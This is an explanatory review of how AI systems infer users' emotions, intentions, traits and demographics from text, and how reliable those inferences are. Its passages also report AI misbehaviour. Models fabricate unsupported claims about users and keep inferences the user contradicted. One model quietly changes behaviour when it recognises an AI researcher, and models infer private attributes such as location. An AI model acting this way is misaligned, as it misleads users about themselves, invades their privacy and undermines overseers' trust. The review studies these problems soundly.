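# How AI systems infer stress, intent and future decisions from text, and where the inference is reliable

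## What is inferred, from what, and how accuracy is measured

Computer systems now use a person's writing to estimate what they feel, hide, intend or will do next. Researchers first used programs that counted words and now mostly use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An estimate may be based on a single message or on years of posts, purchases and clicks. The system's representation of the person, whether a written profile or a pattern of numbers inside a neural network, is called its user model.

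Suppose a manager asks an employee to finish an overdue report, and the employee replies, "Fine. You'll have it tonight." A system might infer that the employee is under stress (a passing state), is generally curt (a lasting trait), has not yet started the report (a concealed fact), means to leave the company (an intention), or will resign before the summer (a future decision).

*Moving From Bilingual Traits to States* adopts the clinical distinction between a state, which is an attribute of a person in a situation, and a trait, which belongs to the person and stays relatively stable across time and situations. Stress is in one respect easier to check than intent or future decisions, since it exists at the moment of writing and the employee can report it. It may still have little effect on word choice. *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* reviews earlier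 research and finds inconsistent results. In some studies people who felt worse used more negative words, but in a more recent one emotion words showed no significant correlation with self-reported emotion.

A trait is harder to infer from one message because a person's state at a single moment is only weakly related to their traits. *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* (Depow and Inzlicht, 2025) cites benchmark figures for the five broad personality traits. A person's report of a single moment correlates with the matching trait at only 0.21 (extraversion) to 0.37 (openness), where 1 would be a perfect match. Since these figures come from people's own reports, even a system that read the employee's mood without error would know little about the employee's temperament. Averages over many moments do considerably better, and psychologists have long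 estimated traits this way.

A writer who is concealing a fact chooses words that hide it. An employee who has not opened the file will pick the same words as one who has nearly finished it, so the system has to rely on slips or on other records.

An intention is what a person currently plans to do, and it can change. *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which about half of the variation in intentions to exercise was change within the same person from one occasion to the next. A future decision has not yet been made when the system predicts it, and intention is only a partial guide to it. The same paper cites a meta-analysis in which 46% of the people who intended to be physically active did not follow through. The reviews that *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* draws on found that intentions explain 18 to 23% of the variance in what people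 do, across a broad range of behaviours. The exact figures will not carry over to decisions such as resigning from a job, but a system that predicts decisions from intentions will make some errors of this kind even when it identifies the intentions correctly.

### The chain from inner state to action

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model is still the usual way to describe such judgements. *Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication* applies it to emotion: a speaker's emotion affects observable cues, and a listener judges the emotion from those cues. Three correlations describe how well this works, and *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* defines them for nurses judging patients. Ecological validity is the correlation between a cue and the true condition, cue utilisation is that between the cue and the judgement, and achievement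 is that between the judgement and the true condition. Measuring them separately helps distinguish two possible causes of low achievement. A system may weigh terse phrasing wrongly, which better training can fix, or terse phrasing may have little to do with stress, in which case more training on it won't help.

Inference from text involves six stages: the person's inner state, what they choose to express, the text, the features or activations a system extracts, the label or probability it produces, and the action that follows. Information can be lost between each stage and the next.

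People hold back some of what they think and feel. *From direct scoring to cue integration* (Yang and Li, 2026) compared several ways of scoring personality from transcripts of spoken answers, collected from 374 people at workplace training sessions. Yang and Li expected the setting to suppress signs of neuroticism, because distress and vulnerability are less acceptable to disclose at work. An employee answering a manager is in the same position. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska, 2026) cites earlier findings that users who expect analysis also stop responding spontaneously and adjust how they write.

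Text leaves out the speaker's or writer's voice and circumstances. Yang and Li worked from transcripts alone, without pauses, speaking rate or loudness, and their speech recognition software got about 8% of characters wrong. Typed messages have no vocal cues to begin with, and a reply of "Fine" doesn't show whether its author was angry or was typing with one hand on a train.

Next the system converts the text into numbers. The oldest method counts words by category; the dictionary that Yang and Li used has 93 categories. A dictionary that lists "fine" as a positive word would score the employee's reply as cheerful. A newer method converts a passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. Large language models compute many layers of such numbers, called activations, before they produce an answer. These models keep far more context than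 a word count does, but they can also mix evidence that should be kept separate. Yang and Li describe a respondent who sounds warm about a character they like, dutiful about an ideal job and critical of a character they reject. A single overall score doesn't show how much of this the model attributed to the respondent's own personality.

A system can label the same input differently each time it runs. Krzemińska and colleagues gave the same segments of call-centre conversations four times to each of three models that accept audio as well as text: GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only 31 of 213 measures of the user's state met their criteria. They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 when scores differ between segments but hardly at all between repeated runs on one segment. For the measures they call affect alignment, the average single-run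 correlation was between 0.45 and 0.78, depending on the model. All three models are now old, and more measures may meet the criteria with current ones. Even a repeatable measure can be inaccurate, since a system can give the same wrong answer every time.

Finally, somebody acts on the inference. The action is usually all or nothing, so it doesn't reflect how uncertain the inference was. For example, if the personnel department calls every employee whose estimated probability of stress is at least 60%, an employee at 61% gets the same call as one at 98%.

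### What an inference is checked against

Researchers measure how often a system is right by comparing its answers with a record called the ground truth. They use three kinds of ground truth, and an accuracy figure means something different for each.

A self-report, or first-party label, comes from the person concerned. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) paired 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences with the interviewees' answers to a personality questionnaire from the same session, and reported clear limits in how well language models recovered the traits. There is no more direct evidence of a feeling than a self-report. However, it does not settle cases where people misjudge themselves, and it is close to useless for identifying concealment, because the person's word is what is in doubt.

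A third-party label is an observer's judgement of a text, made by a reader other than the writer or by another model. Such labels cost little to collect, and developers have used them to build many emotion datasets. They record how a text comes across to a reader. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer-service conversations, writers labelled their own emotions and outside annotators labelled the same messages. Agreement was 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some messages that writers marked as annoyed were marked as neutral by an annotator. These made up 11.7% of all messages that had either of those two labels. A system that matches annotators perfectly will also mistake these writers' annoyance for neutrality.

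A later event, such as a resignation or a purchase, can show whether a prediction came true, but not whether the system correctly inferred the person's state of mind. An employee whom it flagged as resentful may leave because a partner found work abroad. Acting on a prediction also makes its accuracy harder to measure. If a manager sees the flag and lightens the workload, and the employee stays, the case counts as a false alarm even though the warning may have been correct.

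Accuracy depends on whether the inference is about one person or a group, as well as on what is being inferred. *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* compared the mood that newspaper readers reported each day with automated scores of the emotional tone of online posts, and found that the two were closely correlated. The comparison used averages over many people, in which individual errors largely cancel out, so it is not evidence that the same software can tell how one reader feels.

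### The basic measures

Suppose a system reads 1,000 messages and flags those it takes to come from a writer under stress. By their own report, 100 of the writers are stressed. (The counts are invented.)

| | Stressed | Not stressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

- Accuracy is the share of all messages that the system classifies correctly: (80 + 810) / 1,000, or 89%.
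- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags: 80 / 100, or 80%. Machine-learning papers call this recall.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged: 810 / 900, or 90%. The remaining 10% is the false positive rate.
- Positive predictive value (PPV), also known as precision, is the share of flagged messages that are true cases: 80 / 170, or 47%. It falls as the state becomes rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay put.
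- F1 is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, here 0.59. It is high only when both are high, and it ignores the 810 messages that the system rightly left alone.

Accuracy is the measure most likely to mislead. A program that never flagged anyone would score 90% on these messages, one point better than the system in the table, but would find no stressed writers. F1 can also mislead, because it combines false alarms and missed cases into one score. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked people to label the emotions in their own social media posts, then had strangers and five language models from 2024 label the same posts. The models averaged an F1 of 0.40, compared with 0.32 for strangers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer. Both had a precision of 0.38, so the models did better only on recall. They found more of the emotions that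 writers reported, but the labels they gave were no more likely to be correct.

Three further measures recur in this research. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), which for the table is (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764), or 0.53. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) pooled 92 studies and found a correlation of 0.41 between intending to exercise and exercising. Krzemińska and colleagues decided against correlation for their own test because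 it misses systematic shifts. For example, a system that rates everyone's stress exactly two points too high still correlates perfectly with the truth.

Discrimination is how well a system's scores separate cases from non-cases, or rank people in the right order. Calibration is how closely the scores match actual values or frequencies. If a system is well calibrated, about 70% of the messages it gives a 70% probability of stress come from stressed writers. Yang and Li found that when a language model scored personality directly, it preserved some of the rank order, especially for extraversion, but its squared error against the questionnaire results was larger than if it had given everyone the sample average. The design may be partly responsible, since the model answered on a nine-point scale and the questionnaire used a five-point one. Their best-performing method, which included a separate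 step to fit scores to the questionnaire, still reached an average correlation of only 0.26.

### From Grundy to language models

Attempts to have computers model their users are usually traced to the late 1970s, and in particular to Elaine Rich, who wrote her 1979 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University on building and exploiting user models. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) describes her program Grundy, which recommended novels as a librarian would. It asked new users to describe themselves in a few words. Each word it recognised could activate stereotypes, which were sets of characteristics, each with a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000. In Rich's sample session, Grundy inferred from the first name John that the user liked suspense and fast plots and disliked romance. It inferred liberal politics and an interest in religion from the word "jewish", and offered him a novel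 about a woman who nearly becomes a nun. He declined, and after a few questions the program dropped the inference about religion.

Rich preferred inference to long questionnaires partly because psychological experiments had suggested that people report poorly on their own minds. But her test of Grundy also relied on self-reports, and it did not measure whether people enjoyed reading the books Grundy suggested. The 23 users said they might like 102 of the 141 books it chose with the user model (72%), compared with 54 of the 114 it picked at random (47%).

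*Generic User Modeling Systems* (Kobsa, 2001) traces the field from there. Programmers wrote one-off adaptive systems for about a decade, then reusable ones, starting with Tim Finin's GUMS in 1986. Nearly all of these systems represented what the user knew, believed or wanted, and treated behaviour only as evidence for it. Commercial software of the late 1990s largely stopped representing these mental states. Online shops compared a customer's clicks and purchases with those of similar customers and predicted the next purchase directly, often with no record of the interest or plan behind it.

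Language models brought back inferences about the person, without anyone having to write the stereotypes. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for eight attributes, including age, income and place of residence. In one of their examples, GPT-4 placed a commenter in Melbourne because the comment mentioned waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with that city. The best model's first guess matched the researchers' own labels up to 85% of the time. The researchers had labelled the profiles with access to forum names that the models did not see and, for the hardest cases, to search engines. The 85% therefore measures agreement with careful, better-informed readers, and nobody checked the labels against the commenters' actual lives. By the time of *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026),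 researchers were treating such inference from everyday chatbot conversations as central to personalisation and as an emerging privacy risk.

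## How a language model forms a picture of its user

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. Nobody tells it who wrote the text, but information about the writer makes the next word easier to predict, because a retired farmer and a teenage gamer will finish many sentences differently. Training therefore favours activations that carry this information, whether or not the developers wanted it.

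Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, used a toy encyclopedia to show that a language model can infer an author's type from text. Some of the encyclopedia's imaginary authors believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and the rest believed everything in both sets, even where the two contradicted each other. Each article listed ten propositions its author believed. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the text of 10,000 articles without telling it which type of author had written which. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could read the author's type from the network's activations with 98% accuracy. The activations also affected what the network wrote. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one type of author, 89% of its output matched that type.

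Something similar happens with real text. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether a review was favourable, and it predicted good and bad ratings with 92% accuracy. However, this is about as easy a case as one could choose, because reviewers write to express an opinion, and most facts about a writer are less evident in their text.

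Chatbots go through further training, in which people rate their answers. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* that this also encourages models to represent their users, because answers that suit the person get higher ratings. In their example, a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. A model that assumes the user is French will give the rate against the euro. This guess is sensible but could be wrong, since tourists also mention the Eiffel Tower.

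### Implicit and explicit user models

An implicit user model is the information about the user in a network's activations during a conversation. The network computes it from its input text, and nobody can read it without special tools. An explicit user model is information about the user that the system stores outside the network and reuses in later conversations.

The simplest explicit model of a user is a list of short statements about them. *PersistBench* (2026) reports that the software extracts these statements after each turn, as in ChatGPT, or at the end of a session, as in Claude, and that many systems then insert the whole list into the prompt of every new conversation. *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory* (2025) describes a more elaborate design that stores each memory with tags, a timestamp and links to five related memories.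 In this design, a language model also writes and keeps refining a separate profile of key facts. A digital twin goes further and uses one person's record to answer as that person would.

A system can store information about a user without ever using it. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, therefore distinguish memory, which preserves information, from the user model, which is the information a system uses in a particular decision. A preference that the system never retrieves belongs only to memory. Some stored user models are also unreadable because the system has compressed the person's history into an embedding.

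An explicit user model also shapes the implicit one, because the network processes stored text like any other text. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *User awareness in frontier models*, studied this in Claude Code, a programming tool that gives the model the user's e-mail address. They added a memory file with a name and professional background, and compared Claude's behaviour across 280 identities. Claude Sonnet 5 reported 1.4 percentage points less confidence that it would act as it had just said it would when the user was a well-known AI researcher rather than an ordinary user. The effect is small, but the model rarely mentioned recognising the user; an automated check found explicit recognition in its reasoning in only 118 of 14,066 trials across the main experiments.

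### Reading activations with a linear probe

A model's own words are a poor guide to its implicit picture of its user, so researchers look at its activations. Their standard tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that they train on the activations while keeping the model's weights fixed. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built probes for age, gender, race and socio-economic status in three open models from 2024.

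1. Write opening messages that state the user's age ("Hello I am a 16-year-old") and others that give no personal information.
2. Add the words "I think the age of this user is", run the model, and record its activations at one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B this gives a list of 4,096 numbers, h.
3. Learn a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, for each age group and for "no information". The score for a group is w · h + b: multiply each activation by its weight, add up the results and add the constant. The probe's answer is the group with the highest score.
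4. Test the probe on messages held back from training, and repeat the exercise for every layer.
5. Apply the finished probe to new conversations.

On the opening messages, the probes reached 100% accuracy within the first half of the layers. Neplenbroek and colleagues then simulated 14,000 conversations in which a user asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some of these users gave no personal information but mentioned things that stereotypes link to Asian people, such as miso soup. The probe on Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of those conversations, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

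When the simulated user asked directly, the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of their answers. The assumption still affected other answers. For example, when asked for a story about the user at a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Even when users stated their gender, the probe on Llama gave the wrong one up to 38.6% of the time if they went on to discuss interests associated with another gender.

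A model may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested whether models use it by adding the probe's weights for the user's stated group to the activations. By the end of the conversation, each model treated that group as the most likely one in more than 77% of cases. Pushing the activations towards "no information" worked badly, and the models mentioned the stereotyped group even more often in their indirect answers.

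In neutral conversations, such as those about bread or watching films, the probes on Llama and Gemma drifted towards classing the user as a child. The models may have made that assumption, or probes trained on self-introductions may misread the activations that arise later in a conversation.

### Belief Self-Distillation

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that trains on the model's own answers about the users in natural conversations, without relying on self-introductions. A "belief" here is the set of probabilities the model gives to the possible answers when asked about a user. The method has four steps.

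1. Elicit the beliefs. The researchers chose 13 attributes, including gender, income, trust in AI and perceived emotional state (neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad or excited). They put multiple-choice questions about each attribute to the model after a conversation and recorded the probability of each option letter. Models can favour a letter whatever it stands for, so the researchers varied the wording, rotated the options and averaged the results.
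2. Compress. A matrix A turns the activations at the end of the conversation, h, into a shorter list, v = Ah. This user vector has 128 numbers.
3. Write back. A second copy of the model receives the question without the conversation. Another matrix, B, expands the user vector to full length and adds it to the copy's activations, which become h′ + Bv. The copy then answers the question.
4. Train. The researchers adjust only A and B, so as to bring the copy's probabilities, q, as close as possible to the original ones, p. They measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the two sets agree.

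The copy isn't given the conversation, so all its information about this user must come from the 128 numbers. Holmov and colleagues used roughly 27,000 real chatbot conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts. They included the adversarial prompts because ordinary chat contains few hostile or ill-intentioned users. They applied the method to three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

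The short vector kept most of what a probe could find in the full activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes recovered the model's beliefs with an average F1 of 0.67 from the vector and 0.70 from the full activations, compared with 0.32 from random numbers.

To test whether the vector affects the model's answers, the researchers edited it. For gender, they averaged the vectors for users the model inferred to be male, did the same for users it inferred to be female, and added the difference between the two averages to the model's activations. They then repeated the multiple-choice questions. The table shows how often the answer about the targeted attribute flipped.

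| Model | Edit through the user vector | Same kind of edit to raw activations | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The advantage over raw activations is large for Llama and modest for Qwen. The edits are also imprecise. On Llama, editing one attribute changed answers about the other 12 in 37% of cases, so a developer who used the method to correct the gender that the model inferred might also change the income or mood it inferred. The user intent that a model infers also affects whether it refuses a request.

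Holmov and colleagues also trained probes of the older kind on stated cues such as "I don't have much money." These probes scored an F1 of 0.98 to 0.99 on new examples with stated cues, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where chance is about 0.34. The design of the first test explains much of the gap. Each attribute value had four fixed phrasings, which appeared in both the training and the test examples, and only the request after them was new. A probe could therefore score almost perfectly by recognising the phrasing. Natural conversations rarely contain such phrasings, and the hints they do contain seem to register differently in the activations.

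The two tests also defined the correct answer differently. It was the attribute in the cue for stated cues, and the model's own belief for natural conversations. A score of 0.4 on natural conversations therefore means that the probe failed to recover the model's belief, not that the model judged people badly. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on natural conversations and 0.58 to 0.72 on stated cues, which they had never seen. These results cast doubt on the exact percentages in *Reading Between the Prompts*, but they don't overturn its main finding, because the story about K-pop did not depend on a probe.

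### What the model believes and what is true

Belief Self-Distillation decodes a model's beliefs about a person, which may be false. Holmov and colleagues had no information about who the users really were. They decoded the average user vector and found that the three models assume a man from Europe with a middle income, no political leaning, a neutral mood and good intentions. Llama answered "university" for the education of 94% of the users. OLMo judged 82% of them to be emotionally neutral, but nobody knows how many of those users were under stress.

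Choi and colleagues tested a model's inferences about gender using real conversations whose participants had reported their gender in a survey. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to write an imaginary obituary or encyclopedia entry for each user, and took the gender it chose as the one it had inferred. They then trained a decoder, a copy of the model that answers questions about another copy's activations. The decoder's answers matched the model's inference in 73% of cases and the user's own report in 61%. Random guessing between male and female would be right about half the time, so even an accurate reading of this model's inferences is weak evidence of a user's gender.

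The way researchers elicit a belief can also change it. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama for a third-person story about the user, the main character was nearly always a woman. Multiple-choice questions may also introduce biases, and rotating the options removes only those caused by their order.

Most of this work uses small open models because researchers need access to the activations, but there is some evidence from larger ones. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes research on the inner workings of its models, describes a system in which one language model turns activations into a written description and another reconstructs the activations from it. When applied to Claude models up to Opus 4.6, the system produced descriptions that included user traits such as gender.

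### Age, place and income from ordinary text

Anyone who has a person's writing can ask a model what it can infer about them, without examining the model's activations. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) includes a typical post, apparently invented, that complains about traffic near the "Industrial Area roundabout", mentions crowds before the Maghrib prayer and the price of karak (a spiced tea), and recalls coming home from school in 2010 to watch the Asian Games. The place names and customs point to Doha. A schoolchild of 12 to 17 in 2010 would be 28 to 33 in 2026, which matches the paper's estimate of the writer's age. These inferences rest on public facts about places and dates. Inferences about stress have no comparable support, because no phrase indicates stress as specifically as "hook turn" indicates Melbourne.

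Staab and colleagues, whose 2023 study began this line of research, estimated that models made these inferences at 1/100 of the cost of human labellers and in 1/240 of the time. Their best model matched the researchers' labels 85% of the time with one guess and 95% with three. Anonymisation software did not prevent the inferences, because it removed personal details but left regional slang and other indirect clues.

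Two features of the test made high scores easier to reach. The researchers took comments only from forums where people were likely to reveal personal attributes, so a random person's posts would probably reveal less. They also rated the difficulty of each of their 1,184 labels from 1 to 5, and about three quarters fell into the two easiest levels. Only 53 labels were for income, compared with 311 for sex, so the overall figure is weak evidence of how well income can be inferred.

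Newer tests set stricter rules about evidence. *GraphProfiler* (2026) allows a model to estimate age from school or career timelines, children's ages or retirement, but forbids guesses from stereotypes and requires the answer "Unknown" if the texts don't support an inference. *InferPriv* (2026) gives the model one outgoing message and allows up to three guesses about a private attribute, with instructions to leave a position empty rather than fill it arbitrarily. Letting the model decline to answer matters because a model that must always answer will guess even when the text contains no evidence.

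Current models go beyond the evidence when a task invites it. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tested 12 models, nine of them released in 2026. Each model received three facts about an invented user, typically an occupation and a hobby or two, and completed six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's apartment. Another model judged whether the three facts supported each claim, and its judgments matched a human annotator's on 95% of a sample of 400 claims. The share of unsupported claims ranged from 35% to 49% across models, including 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 35.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 38.5% for GPT-5.5.

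When the task was to identify what stresses the user most, 40% of the claims in the responses were unsupported, compared with 58% for the apartment task and 27% for the gift task. These rates partly reflect the tasks, since nobody can describe an unseen apartment without making things up. An unsupported claim may also be true. But when Sun and colleagues asked the same models to list what they could infer and link each item to its evidence, only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences were incorrect. Asking a model for evidence will therefore produce a much more cautious picture of the user than asking it for a personal touch.

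The accuracy of current models' inferences about real people is harder to establish. *Beyond PII* (2025) notes a lack of real-world datasets for testing such inference. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) found that only 5.8% of published work on language model privacy addressed indirect inference of personal attributes. Some of the evidence is anecdotal, such as reports from April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini could often identify where users had taken ordinary photographs.

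### How a wrong guess persists in memory

A wrong guess in an implicit user model may last only one conversation, but if the system stores it, it can affect every later one. Suppose the employee who replied "Fine. You'll have it tonight" had been writing to a workplace assistant with a memory. The assistant might store "User is stressed about work." The next session's prompt would then contain that sentence, with nothing to show that it began as a guess about one curt reply. The model would use it to interpret later messages and might infer more from it, such as a poor relationship with the manager. Even if the guess was right that day, the stored sentence presents a temporary state as something like a lasting trait.

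*When Errors Become Memories* (2026) describes a loop in which a system stores a mistaken response and retrieves it when generating later ones. These errors can persist, fade, or re-emerge after they seem to have gone.

In a small pilot of the same process, Sun and colleagues had each model keep and update a profile of the user over eight rounds of conversation. The number of inferred attributes grew from an average of 18.5 to 125 in GPT-5.5's profiles, and from 15.5 to 104.5 in Claude Opus 4.6's. The five models that accumulated the most removed only 0.4% to 5% of their entries from one round to the next. GPT-5.5 inferred an "urban professional lifestyle" in round two and kept it after the user described, in round seven, visiting a big city for the first time. The researchers found no case in which any model withdrew an inference because the user had contradicted it. The pilot had only two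 invented users, and its instructions told the models to retain earlier attributes, so the growth is unsurprising. The failure to withdraw contradicted inferences is more worrying. Even Grundy, the 1979 book recommender, dropped its guess about a user's religion after he turned down a book.

A memory system has to keep what remains true as well as remove what is outdated, so deleting more entries would not solve the problem. *DynamicMem* (2026) tested five memory systems on invented users whose habits and circumstances changed over 15 months. None managed both to keep the facts that stayed true and to overwrite those that changed. The mechanism that protected stable facts tended to prevent the system from replacing outdated ones. The systems reconstructed the user's profile steadily less accurately as the history grew, especially for preferences they had to infer from scattered behaviour.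 Over 93% of the failures came from what the memory supplied rather than from the model that used it, so a better language model alone would fix few of them.

Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each stored item as stated by the user, inferred from specific evidence, or generated without evidence. In *Don't Box Me In*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a similar memory that keeps observed facts apart from inferred beliefs, desires and intentions. It can add, revise or retract an entry when confidence in the change exceeds a threshold. But a language model produces the confidence score, so the system can still make a wrong change if the model scores it highly.

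Users can catch some of these errors if the system lets them see and edit what it has stored. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports interviews in which people complained that memories were inaccurate and that they didn't know how the system created them. One participant wanted a way to correct memories, and another thought users should edit the memory themselves, without the model refining it.

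## Inferring emotion from phrasing

Before a chatbot can store a note such as "User is stressed about work", it has to infer a feeling from what someone wrote. The three main methods are counting emotion words, training a classifier on labelled posts, and asking a language model. Li and colleagues, who compared strangers' and models' labels with the writers' own, give "I love morning classes" as a sentence that shows how the methods differ. The writer may enjoy early starts or may be complaining about them.

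### Counting emotion words

The simplest tool is a dictionary, a list of words that its makers have linked to emotions. *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion* (Munin, Ong and colleagues, 2025) divides dictionaries into three types. Word-counting dictionaries, such as LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) and the NRC Emotion Lexicon, give the share of a text's words that belong to a category. If "love" is the only positive word in a four-word sentence, the sentence is 25% positive. Word-weighting dictionaries give words different strengths, so "furious" adds more anger than "annoyed". Rule-based dictionaries, such as VADER, also account for qualifiers and punctuation, so they score "hardly annoyed" differently from "very annoyed!".

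All three types would rate "I love morning classes" as positive. Adding an exclamation mark would raise VADER's score, even if the writer used it to emphasize sarcasm.

Munin and colleagues compared dictionary scores with people's own reports in three sets of texts. In 193 spoken stories about very positive or very negative events, the scores for overall tone correlated with the speakers' ratings at 0.51 to 0.64. In 602 written accounts of rejecting another person, the correlations were only 0.07 to 0.20. In 3,311 transcripts of video calls between strangers, they ranged from −0.14 to 0.07, and no association held in both of the samples the researchers analysed.

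The choice of dictionary made little difference, but the kind of text mattered a great deal. The spoken stories suited the method because the speakers chose events at both extremes and described how those events affected them. Everyone in the second set described the same kind of unpleasant episode, which left less variation to detect. The strangers on the video calls each said about 2,500 words, but they were getting to know each other and probably talked little about how they felt at that moment.

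### Training a classifier on labelled posts

A classifier learns from labelled examples which emotions go with which texts. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) provides a widely used set of 58,009 Reddit comments, each 3 to 30 words or punctuation marks long. At least three raters read each comment and selected the emotions they thought the writer was expressing, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". They didn't see who had written the comment, which forum it came from or what it replied to. At least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but three or more agreed for only 31%.

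Demszky and colleagues then trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to predict the raters' labels. It reached a macro F1 of 0.46. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the 28 labels, so rare emotions count as much as common ones. A later BERT model, described in *Emo Pillars* (2025), reached 0.54.

Much of this performance comes from individual words. *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (Alvarez-Gonzalez, Kaltenbrunner and Gómez, 2021) reports that a simple statistical model based on word frequencies scored 0.47 on GoEmotions, while the paper's best BERT model scored 0.48.

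The classifier's output for "I love morning classes." depends on how raters labelled similar comments. If they took most comments containing "I love" at face value, the classifier will give "love" or "joy" a high probability. It can learn to detect sarcasm only from comments where the raters noticed it, and they had no context.

### Prompting a language model

A language model can label emotions without task-specific training examples. The user gives it the text and a list of emotions, sometimes with a few worked examples, and asks which ones apply. The model can use general knowledge that a dictionary lacks, such as the fact that students often grumble about early lectures. Its output might be "joy", "annoyance", or a note that the sentence could express either. If the previous message was "Three hours' sleep again", the model can use that too.

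The prompt affects how a model reads emotion. In early tests for *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026) noticed that their model leaned towards strong emotions, so they told it to choose the weakest value that the text supported. Asking a model to reason step by step, which helps with arithmetic, can make it worse at recognising emotions. When Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tried this on seven models in *Fluent but Unfeeling*, the average share of emotion words the models guessed correctly fell from 21% to 17%, although GPT-4o was barely affected.

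However good the prompt, four words don't contain enough information to settle whether this writer was pleased.

### What readers see and what writers report

A reader who takes "I love morning classes" as sincere may be right about how it comes across to most people but still wrong about whether the writer was pleased, which only the writer can report directly.

Language models agree closely with people about the emotions associated with words. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o's ratings of single words for happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93. The correlation was 0.90 for valence (how negative or positive a word is) and 0.79 for arousal (how calm or excited). The experiment shows that GPT-4o has learned what people associate with words,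 but it did not test whether the model can identify what somebody felt when writing them, because the words on a list have no writer whose feelings could be checked.

High agreement with readers is also weak evidence of agreement with writers. Suppose a model's scores correlate with readers' scores at a = 0.9, and readers' scores correlate with writers' own at b = 0.35. The correlation between the model's scores and the writers' must then lie within √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) of ab, or between about −0.09 and 0.72. If the model has learned only what readers see, and its remaining errors are unrelated to the writers' feelings, the correlation will be ab, or about 0.32.

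Alvarez-Gonzalez and colleagues compared writers' and readers' labels on a large scale. They used GoEmotions and posts from Vent, a social network whose members tag each post with their own emotional state. Their best models reached an F1 of 0.57 on GoEmotions and 0.21 on Vent, this time pooling all the labels instead of averaging over emotions. Part of the drop must come from the longer list, since Vent had 88 labels and GoEmotions 28. But the researchers also asked readers to label Vent posts. The models predicted the writers' labels better than these readers did, and were even better at predicting the readers' labels.

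### Authors compared with strangers and models

Li and colleagues measured the gap by having people and language models label the same posts with the same 28 GoEmotions categories. They recruited 123 social media users in the United States, who uploaded 729 of their own recent posts and marked every emotion they believed each post expressed. Six strangers then labelled each post. Three matched the author in age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. Five language models also labelled every post: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

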